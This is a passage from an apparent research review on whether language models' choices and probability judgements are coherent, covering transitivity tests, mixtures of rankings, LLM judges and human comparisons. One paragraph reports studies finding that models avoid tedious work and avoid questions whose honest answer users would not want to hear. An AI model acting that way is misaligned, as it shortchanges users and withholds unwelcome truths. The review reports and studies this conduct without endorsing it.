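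Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning. The researchers speculate that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one. The comparison is weak evidence about general capability, because small models are more likely to have missed the differences between steps. Ministral 3B ordered two steps correctly only 90.8 per cent of the time, against 99.0 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, yet it had more curves that never fell. If a model barely distinguishes the steps, it may treat them all alike when comparing them with something else.

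### Religion, freedom and saving species

The differences between subjects are the most direct evidence of how widespread incoherence is. With reasoning on, an average of 89 per cent of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. With reasoning off, the figures were 68, 40 and 38 per cent. Under the same simple assumption as before, 89 per cent corresponds to about a 2 per cent chance of falling at each step, and 39 per cent to about 15 per cent.

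These averages don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the group without it includes the base model and two small models that have no reasoning mode. It is cleaner to compare the same model with and without reasoning. On that comparison, reasoning seems to have helped the weakest model most, and to have made the least difference in the subjects where scores were lowest. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 56 to 90 per cent for life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent for religion. Opus 4.6 went from 93 to 100 per cent for life and species, and from 43 to 47 per cent for religion.

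This pattern fits Goldstein's expectation that incoherence should follow disagreement in the training texts, even if his mechanism can't explain individual falls. The researchers argue that the pattern also rules out ordinary noise, because noise would affect every subject equally. That doesn't follow, because noise affects choices more when the options are close in value, and some subjects may involve closer comparisons than others. If most models consider saving a species far more important than the comparison outcomes, their curves will stay near 100 per cent and have little chance to fall. One could check this by comparing subjects only where the win rates are equally close to 50 per cent.

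The scores for the subjects at the extremes are also based on very little data. The 100 ladders include 29 about American politics, but only four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. A model's score for religion therefore comes from 30 curves that all use the same seven sentences. GPT-5.4's improvement from 7 to 10 per cent is a change from two curves to three. One badly worded step could make most of the 30 fall at the same place.

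The larger categories provide better evidence that reasoning helps more on some subjects than others. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini improved from 58 to 86 per cent on global politics, which has seven ladders, but only from 29 to 36 per cent on personal freedom. Moral judgements also vary in coherence within a single subject. Wasson and colleagues found that whether a model's choices fit one ranking depends on how severe the violations are.

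If the differences between subjects persist when more ladders are tested, models would resemble Ben, whose choices were orderly except when both options were food. But religion and personal freedom affect many other choices. An interpretationist could still say that GPT-5.4 wants to protect species while declining to say what it wants for religious life. It would be harder to attribute general political values to it, since many of them depend on how much freedom people should have.

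### Gambles and prices

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders. A model failed if its choice changed or if it called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they checked sets of three choices, some about money and some about moral questions, such as whether to lie to save a life.

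Continuity rules out sudden jumps in how a chooser values chances. To test it, the researchers offered models either $20 for certain or a gamble that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of winning $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five percentage points. A model should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble once and not switch back. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which one a chooser prefers. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67 per cent chance of $30 to a 67 per cent chance of $20 when both gambles otherwise pay $10.

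Andrews describes the violations overall as widespread, but models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across several model families and sizes. Some models without reasoning hardly responded to how much a gamble was worth. With reasoning on, by contrast, Qwen3, a small open model from Alibaba, took a gamble almost exactly when its average payout exceeded the sure amount.

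It's less clear what these results show about a model's own preferences. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximize its money, so a failure could be an arithmetic mistake in pursuing that goal. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match its choice. When asked to pick between $20 and $30, one version of Qwen3 reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", then chose the $30.

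Tak and colleagues also told models to pretend to feel various emotions. A model pretending to be even mildly afraid never gambled, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. Telling a model to play a frightened character can apparently change its preferences greatly while leaving them almost as coherent. Someone who attributes preferences to characters would expect this, though here the user asked for the character.

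The clearest opportunity for a money pump came from a question about household goods. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an item, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Every model tested did the reverse on average. If a model will sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $10, a dealer can make $2 each time they buy the mug and sell it back. The human bias prevents some worthwhile trades, but it can't be exploited in this way.

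In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in models' estimates of what other people want. If a model estimates that someone would pay $80 for a coffee machine and $30 for a toaster, it should also estimate that $50 would make up for receiving the toaster instead of the coffee machine. They tested relationships of this kind and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers. The answers are beliefs about another person's desires, so they don't show that the model's own desires are incoherent.

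The choices between investments that Buchanan and Foster studied were much more orderly. Their twelve models always or almost always preferred a higher return for the same risk and responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. Many curves in *Incoherent Values?* failed a similar requirement, but there the models had to compare verbal descriptions from unrelated subjects instead of two pairs of numbers. Buchanan and Foster note that an option's position in the list affects the ranking only when the options are almost equally good, so irrelevant details may cause incoherence mainly in close choices.

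### Probability judgements

For interpretationists, incoherent beliefs matter too, because choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Andrews proposes measuring incoherent beliefs by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, a bettor could put 50 cents against each and be certain to make 10 cents. The measure is zero only when some consistent set of probabilities fits all the model's answers.

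Andrews cites several studies that found incoherent probability judgements, even in models that reason at length. But in one of the studies, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts during training also made its forecasts more consistent with one another, although consistency wasn't part of the reward.

More recent models come close to coherence on at least one demanding test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability. Suppose the chance of snow is 30 per cent, and a train is late 80 per cent of the time when it snows and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The overall chance of a late train must then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent. The models had to infer probabilities like these from records in the prompt, and each answered the same 1,590 questions. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish lasting incoherence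 from the effects of rewording.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their answers missed the required total by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for a probability near 50 per cent. Turning reasoning on helped, but longer reasoning didn't predict greater coherence. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

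Models do much worse on a strict test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' beliefs from their internal activity and checked whether the estimates satisfied four inequalities that link the probabilities of different statements. No model satisfied all four more than 0.206 per cent of the time in any subject. But the test allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so almost any physical system would fail it, including a person whose beliefs were sensible for every practical purpose. The paper treats stability as a matter of degree, and also measures how far the estimates are from coherence.

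A model could have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences and still fail to combine them. For example, it might assign rain an 80 per cent probability, prefer staying dry, and still choose to leave the umbrella at home. Andrews describes a way to test whether one set of beliefs and one utility function explain all of a model's investments. He says that nobody seems to have applied this test to language models, but he cites work in which models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their decisions.

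### General principles and particular cases

A model might have a coherent ranking when asked about general principles and a different one when asked about particular cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as morality, risk, fairness and returning favours, and asked the models each question in ten further wordings. They then asked about specific situations where the same principle should apply, and measured how much the probability of following it changed.

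On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal), the average change was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 shifted most on returning favours, by an average of 0.617, and least on fairness, by 0.203. Gemini shifted by only 0.288 on returning favours. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed completely.

Some of these changes aren't inconsistent. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in one of the specific cases a car swerves into two people to avoid five. Someone could consistently accept the first sacrifice and reject the second. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, but in the specific case the model plays Peter or Kate and chooses a partner. Believing that most people want something doesn't commit anyone to wanting it too. The averages therefore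 combine real conflicts with reasonable differences between answers to different questions.

Gu and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation because they expected a model to adjust later answers to fit earlier ones in the same chat. Goldstein relies on this effect when he says that a model could be coherent within a conversation.

### Choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that the specific cases in *Alignment Revisited* are still hypothetical, because the model's answer doesn't control a real car. In its own experiments, models had to carry out the task they chose. Goldstein, who argued in 2024 that preference cycles are inevitable, helped supervise the project.

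In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the expected length of the output was the same. In a second experiment, they chose which of two Quora questions to answer. In a third, they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a collection that covers 44 occupations. The researchers stopped the models' work on the professional tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models couldn't know that when they chose.

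More capable models had fewer preference cycles, even when they had to do the work. *Incoherent Values?* found no such trend, possibly because a ladder tests much smaller differences than three randomly chosen tasks do.

The Quora experiment also partly explains choices by general features. The researchers used models to label 514 questions on 15 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the choices of the 20 models tested. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. By the researchers' estimate, this feature would reduce an otherwise even chance of choosing a question to about 14 per cent. A desire to avoid giving unwelcome news could predict choices about new questions. However, the models that labelled the features agreed with one another only moderately, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

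Doing a task has real consequences for the user, but it isn't obviously good or bad for the model. The model also states its choice on the first line, before doing any of the work. Still, models choose differently between tedious and creative tasks, which shows that the choice depends on what the work involves, and more capable models tend to avoid tedious work more.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and estimated from those choices how the models weighed different mistakes, such as a false alarm against a missed case. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. This gives interpretationists a reason to put more weight on what a model does than on what it says it values.

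The advantage may not carry over to very different situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studied agents that interact strategically. Preferences measured in separate tasks didn't consistently explain how the agents behaved. The researchers got better results by estimating an agent's preferences and decision-making flaws together, from its behaviour in the interaction itself. They found that agents with similar priorities could act differently because they planned differently, chose less consistently or reacted more strongly to earlier moves.

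This suggests that some apparent changes in preference are really differences in skill. But the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preference from skill. An agent that gives up a large later reward for a small immediate one might care little about the future, or it might want the larger reward but plan badly. On Lewis's view, there may be no fact about which explanation is correct.

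## Whether the cycles are noise, stable cycles or a mixture of rankings

A model that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A might have one ranking and make mistakes. It might also switch between several rankings, or choose within each pair in a way that fits no ranking, in which case the cycle persists however often we repeat the questions. Occasional mistakes are compatible with ordinary desires, but a persistent cycle is much harder to explain by attributing desires to the model.

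Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models' choices fit one ranking or several. Chawla and colleagues conclude that several rankings describe the models better than one. Wasson and colleagues found that models' moral choices fit a single ranking far more often than a mixture.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing: physical harm, hurt feelings, unfairness, restricting someone's liberty, and offences against authority, loyalty and sanctity. They arranged the descriptions in six blocks, each with one description of each kind. In the most severe block, physical harm is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and disloyalty is a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The seven descriptions in a block make 21 pairs. Each model went through every block in two orders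 of presentation, producing 12 sets of 21 choices.

The models had to answer "1" or "2". Because the researchers used token probabilities instead of repeated trials, the results contain no sampling error. But this method only works if the model answers immediately, so it rules out reasoning. It also excludes Claude models, because Anthropic doesn't make their token probabilities available.

The researchers tested for a single ranking at the one-half and nine-tenths thresholds, and also checked whether any mixture of rankings could produce each model's probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

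| Model | One ranking, at least half the time | One ranking, at least nine-tenths | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

In the other 24 sets, the majority choices contained at least one cycle. Fifteen of these sets had only one cyclic group of three options, which a single near-tie could have caused. Across all 60 sets, only 39 of the 2,100 groups of three were cyclic. That is just under 2 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent we would expect if each choice were made by coin toss.

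One cycle looks more stable. It involves a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a cycle among these three that appeared in both orders of presentation, so a habit of choosing by position can't explain it. However, the paper doesn't report how large the majorities were, so they may have been narrow.

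### Reversing the order

Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the results in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, and in eight of these it changed whether the choices fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, giving the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks. DeepSeek did so in one block, and the other three models did so in none.

Grok's choices in the most severe block show how large the effect can be. In the original order, Grok treated a man who stops his wife leaving home as the worst of the seven and the ambassador's joke as the least bad. When the order was reversed, the two switched places. Grok changed its verdict on 20 of the 21 pairs, which means it chose the same position both times in each of those 20.

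Yet Grok's choices in the reversed order passed all three tests, and no other set of its choices passed at nine-tenths. A program that always picked the first description would do just as well if the researchers listed the pairs in a consistent order. So even a decisive, transitive ranking can result mostly from the order in which the descriptions appear.

Mazeika and colleagues might reply that a model forced to choose may express indifference by always picking the option in the same position. But Grok would then be indifferent between a man confining his wife and an ambassador's joke, which wouldn't support the view that Grok weighs moral values.

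### How averaging makes choices look transitive

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. After averaging, four models fit a single ranking, and those four also fit a mixture of rankings. The change was greatest for Gemini, which had fit a mixture in none of its 12 separate sets.

Averaging a model's choices across two orders can make them fit a mixture of rankings even when the choices in neither order do. Suppose that in one order a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. No mixture of rankings could produce this, because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. Suppose that in the other order the model always picks B over A and C over B, and again picks A over C half the time, which no mixture could produce either. Averaging the two orders gives 50 per cent for every pair, as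 would an equal mixture of the rankings ABC and CBA.

If each set of choices comes from a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because we can combine the mixtures. But averaging can still add cycles. Llama's averaged choices contained 11 cyclic groups of three, although none of its separate sets had more than five.

The researchers call the averaged rankings an artefact, which is right if "rankings" means those that produced the choices. They overstate slightly when they say that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate sets, because their results list GPT-5.2's averaged ranking twice, for the two orders of the fourth block. The averages also reflect a real tendency, since 28 of the 36 separate rankings put physical harm first or second.

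That tendency may reflect the severity of the examples rather than moral principles, though. Human raters considered the example of physical harm worse than the example of disloyalty in every block, so a model that responded only to severity would also tend to put physical harm near the top and disloyalty near the bottom.

### More inconsistency than equal noise allows

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four tasks. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. Some of the models reasoned before answering, unlike those in the moral study.

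The researchers estimated how many failures of strong stochastic transitivity a single set of utilities plus noise would produce. They calculated how often each item won on average, then fitted a curve that predicts the result of each pair from the difference between the two averages. Their only requirement was that a bigger difference never make the item with the higher average less likely to win. They then used the curve to simulate the experiment 1,000 times.

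The real choices had more failures than the simulations in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess persisted when the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so it can't come entirely from pooling different prompts. In the moral task, Gemma 3 12B typically exceeded the simulations by 0.086 per group of three, and GPT-OSS 20B by 0.026.

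The paper's conclusion that these results rule out a single ranking is less certain. Suppose someone likes Paris and Rome about equally and chooses between them according to her mood. She always prefers a trip to Paris with $10 in cash to the same trip without it. But the $10 makes little difference when the alternative is Rome, so she picks Paris with the cash over Rome only 52 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires her to pick it over Rome 100 per cent of the time, because she always picks it over Paris without the cash. Her choices fall far short of that, although her preferences are sensible.

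She fails the test because her mood affects both Paris trips together, while the test assumes that each option's noise is independent. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of shared noise from several rankings.

### How many rankings?

The researchers next fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. They report an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how often each one is used. This number is 2 if two rankings are used equally often, but about 1.4 if one of them is used 90 per cent of the time. Asterisks mark estimates for which the fitting procedure didn't converge properly.

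| Model | Moral choices | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

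The number of rankings needed doesn't depend simply on whether a question has a correct answer. Gemma 4 needed only one ranking for moral choices but about three for jokes. Olmo needed nearly five for city populations, even though cities have a correct order by population.

In the factual tasks, the extra rankings often reflect confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. The ranking that DeepSeek-R1 uses most puts it 41st out of the 50 cities, while two others put it third. This might mean that the model has several rankings, or that it has one and is very unsure where Denver belongs. A Thurstonian model could represent the second possibility by giving Denver a large variance, but Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with models that have the same kind of noise for every city.

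The mixture usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as the models with one ranking. Its advantage was largest for moral choices and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. So the estimate that Olmo has nearly five rankings of cities shouldn't be taken too literally.

Switching between several rankings also can't explain all the inconsistency. Olmo needed only one ranking for half-lives, yet its typical excess of failures there was 0.077, one of the highest in the study. Gemma 4 needed only one for moral choices, and its failures still exceeded those in the simulations by 0.033.

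Counting rankings from separate choices between pairs has a more basic difficulty. A model that follows ABC half the time and CBA the other half will choose each option in every pair 50 per cent of the time, as if it were tossing coins. Different mixtures of rankings can produce the same probabilities, so the estimated number depends partly on the fitting procedure's assumptions. The researchers tested the procedure on artificial data and found that it worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five, which is close to the estimates for DeepSeek-R1 (4.89) and Olmo (4.86).

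### Two meanings of "random utility"

The two studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use the term "random utility" differently. Chawla and colleagues use it for a chooser with one fixed utility for each option, plus independent noise of the same kind on each. Wasson and colleagues use it for any mixture of rankings.

A fixed utility with independent noise is a special case of a mixture of rankings, because each draw of the noise produces a ranking of the options. A chooser can therefore fail the test used by Chawla and colleagues and still fit a mixture, as the traveller does. But if no mixture fits a chooser, no fixed utility with that kind of noise fits it either.

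There is a simple condition that every mixture of rankings must meet. Suppose the rankings with A above B have a total probability of 0.8, and so do the rankings with B above C. These add up to 1.6, so the rankings that do both must have a probability of at least 0.6. Every one of them also has A above C, so the model must choose A over C at least 60 per cent of the time. In general,

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1.

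This is called the triangle condition. With up to five options, checking it for every group of three in every order is enough. With seven options, the probabilities must meet further requirements, so Wasson and colleagues checked directly whether any combination of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce each set of probabilities.

The table compares the tests on invented probabilities. The second row shows the traveller's case, where A is Paris plus $10, B is Paris and C is Rome.

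| A over B | B over C | A over C | Do majorities fit one ranking? | Strong stochastic transitivity? | Triangle sum (at most 1 to pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Yes | No | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Yes | No | 1.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | No | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No | No | 1.85 |

The third row has one clear ranking, but no mixture of rankings could produce its percentages. The model almost always picks A over B and B over C, so under any mixture it would pick A over C at least 90 per cent of the time, but it does so only 85 per cent of the time. The fourth row has a cycle that a mixture can easily produce.

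The triangle condition also applies to the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted. Their model includes noise and random answers, but both are equivalent to adding more rankings. So the model couldn't exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets of moral choices that failed the mixture test, however many rankings it used.

This doesn't contradict their finding that a mixture often predicts better than one ranking, because a description can be wrong in detail and still predict better than a simpler one. They also fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders, and pooling makes a good fit easier. Suppose a model used the ranking ABC whenever the prompt listed the options in one order and CBA whenever it listed them in the other. A mixture would fit the pooled answers perfectly, but we could predict the answers much better by looking at the prompt.

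Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose perspectives combine to produce each answer. If the order of the options selects the perspective, that description seems too generous. One could test this by fitting the mixture of rankings separately for each wording and order, and checking whether it still predicts better than a single ranking does.

### Testing Goldstein's assumption

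The moral choices test Goldstein's explanation of preference cycles. In his four-ranking example, the token probabilities come from a mixture of transitive rankings, yet the model's choices form a cycle. If the moral choices arose this way, every set of them would fit a mixture, and some sets would also contain cycles.

Counting the results for the 60 sets gives almost the opposite.

| | Majorities fit one ranking | Majorities contain a cycle |
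|---|---|---|
| A mixture of rankings fits | 13 | 0 |
| No mixture of rankings fits | 23 | 24 |

Goldstein's pattern, cycles that fit a mixture of rankings, would appear in the top right, which contains no sets. All 24 sets with cycles failed the mixture test. Every set that fits a mixture also fits a single ranking, so we don't need several rankings to explain which option the model favours in those sets.

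The models therefore have some cycles, as he predicts, but his mechanism doesn't account for them. This doesn't refute his argument, which is only about what would happen if token probabilities were semantically coherent.

The mixture test is strict, however. A model that chose A over B and B over C with a probability of 0.999 each, and A over C with a probability of 0.99, would fail it, although hardly anyone would call that model incoherent. Wasson and colleagues don't report how far each set was from passing, and their paper has a placeholder where it should state how much numerical error they allowed, so some of the 47 failures could be trivial. The 24 sets with cycles are more informative, because they also failed the much easier test of following one ranking at least half the time.

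Post-training may also matter, since it can make choices too one-sided for Goldstein's kind of cycle. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, an earlier study from the same research group, found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 were generally transitive, with violations only in the versions trained to chat or follow instructions. This is consistent with the idea that post-training can disturb a coherent set of probabilities, though the study used gambles and much older models.

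Reasoning might also help, as it did in the axiom tests that Andrews describes, but Wasson and colleagues leave open whether it would make moral choices more transitive.

### A larger test of mixtures

In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model chose 2,000 times from each of 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, with the watches in random order. The menus included every pair and every group of three.

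No mixture of rankings could explain either model's choices. Averaging over the different orders can't have caused this, because if the choices in each order fit a mixture of rankings, their average would too.

But the result doesn't show that either model had a preference cycle. Only 153 of the menus were pairs, and a mixture of rankings can fail to fit choices from larger menus for other reasons. In a mixture, for example, adding a watch to a menu can never make the model more likely to pick one of the watches already there. If a worse, overpriced watch made a similar one look like a bargain, the model could violate this rule even if its choices between pairs were not circular.

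With about 17.6 million answers per model, the test can also detect tiny departures from a mixture. Chang and colleagues found a smaller departure for DeepSeek V4 Flash than for GPT-6 Luna, but their measure combines all the menus and doesn't show how many choices would have to change to fit a mixture. The study is good evidence that these models' choices aren't an exact mixture of rankings, but much weaker evidence about how incoherent the models are.

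### Models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two models has given a better answer. If the judge's preferences are circular, the winner can depend on which answers it compares. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. Each judge compared three models' answers to the same instruction in pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

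GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed cycles on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements formed cycles on 21 to 23 per cent of instructions whichever models it compared, which is close to the rate coin tosses would produce.

The order of the answers explains many of the cycles, but not all. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed much less often, but it still had some cycles on instructions where none of them changed.

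Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may use different criteria for different pairs. It might prefer answer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is more complete. The professor who ranks job offers sometimes by title and sometimes by pay does something similar. Such a cycle can be stable, without any noise or switching between complete rankings of the answers.

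When the researchers averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared. This average is useful for judging which model is better overall, but as with the moral choices, it doesn't show that the individual judgements were transitive.

Changing the prompt didn't help much. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but produced more cycles. The judge may have relied less on position and more on criteria that shifted between comparisons. *ELSPR* (2025) also notes that prompt changes had helped only to a limited extent, and tries instead to clean up the data used to train judges.

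### What each explanation means for desires

If a model's cycles are noise around one ranking, an interpretationist can attribute desires to it fairly easily. On the moral choices, 36 of the 60 sets are compatible with one ranking with some mistakes.

In 23 of those sets, though, the mistakes can't come from independent noise on each option, because that would produce a mixture of rankings. They would have to depend on which two options are being compared. A model might make more mistakes when comparing A with C than when comparing either with B, perhaps because A and C are harder to compare. We could still say which option the model wants more. But we couldn't safely use its choice probabilities to measure how much more it wants that option, as Mazeika and colleagues do when they estimate utilities.

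Random mistakes don't explain why a model follows one ranking when the options come in one order and nearly the reverse ranking when they come in the other. Grok's choices in the most severe block are easier to predict from position than from any moral ranking, so they give us almost no reason to attribute moral desires to it.

If a model does switch between several rankings, we could attribute to it only the desires on which they agree, or treat each ranking as a different chooser. Either way, it would help if each ranking made sense by itself. Gemma 4's single moral ranking does, since it puts children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Gemma 3's rankings are harder to interpret. Following one of them, the model would save a pregnant woman but sacrifice a child in a stroller. Such a ranking may improve predictions without representing anything we would recognize as values.

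If a model used several rankings to answer factual questions, that would mean its beliefs were unstable, rather than its desires. DeepSeek-R1 might want to give the correct answer every time but be confused about the size of Denver.

A stable cycle that fits no ranking is the most direct problem for attributing desires, but only for desires about the options in the cycle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek seem to have no consistent view on which of the interrupted speech, the insult and the general's remark is worst. Under Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between irrational and arational systems, the models could still have moral preferences and be irrational about these three cases. We could test this by looking for the kind of evidence Hofweber and colleagues want for beliefs. If we showed GPT-5.2 its three verdicts together, and it revised one and kept to the revision in new conversations with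 the descriptions in either order, it would be reasonable to call the original cycle a mistake.

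## How coherent human choices are, and whether humans are the right standard

Goldstein suggests that a language model might not need to be ideally rational to have beliefs and desires. Being as coherent as a human might be enough to fit the folk stereotype of someone with beliefs and desires. Whether models meet that standard depends on how coherent people are, which researchers have disputed since the 1950s.

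### Marriage partners and gambles

In 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and money, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and money. Anyone who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three traits will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

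Seventeen students produced this cycle, and none produced the opposite one. Coin tosses would have produced about as many cycles, but half would have run the other way. Still, a student could produce the same cycle by changing her mind between choices. If she judged each pair by a single trait, picked at random each time, she would produce the predicted cycle 30 per cent of the time and the opposite one 4 per cent of the time. Because each student saw each pair only once, we can't tell whether the cycles came from stable cyclic preferences or from students changing their minds.

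In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two gambles at a time, and he repeated the questions. The five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to take the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last.

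*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested 18 students and invited back the eight who showed this pattern. These eight chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other questions in between, and played one of their chosen gambles for real money each week. Tversky reported that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and their corrected test left only one clear violation. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and put the number at three. Even Tversky's original figure doesn't show that five in eight people have cyclic preferences, because he had selected the students most likely to have them.

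### An adviser who changes her mind

*Transitivity of preferences*, a 2011 paper by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, argues that even a genuine violation of weak stochastic transitivity needn't be a violation of transitivity. They imagine a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She does this because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive every day, but it changes with the building.

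The three researchers therefore asked whether a mixture of rankings could have produced people's choices. They reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, many of them designed to produce cycles. Violations appeared at a rate of roughly 5 per cent, which is about what we would expect from false alarms alone.

Others think that some human cycles are real. Ranyard and colleagues report strong evidence, across four replications of Tversky's experiment, against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20 per cent of participants and against a mixture of rankings for about a quarter. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that the mixture approach assumes a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, which is questionable if people remember what they chose last time.

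Regenwetter's defence of human rationality could also apply to language models. The adviser's choices have the same structure as those of the model in Goldstein's four-ranking example. If her choices count as transitive, so do the model's. We would need some other reason to treat them differently, such as being able to predict the adviser's choice from where she is teaching.

### People and models on similar questions

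In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested the moral preferences of 28 people. Wasson and colleagues based their language model experiment on this study, so the results look easy to compare.

| Test | People | Models, each set of choices separately | Models, averaged over 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, at least half the time | 28 of 28 | 36 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
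| Mixture of rankings | 28 of 28 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 5 |
| One ranking, with few errors | Performed poorly | 8 of 60 | 0 of 5 |

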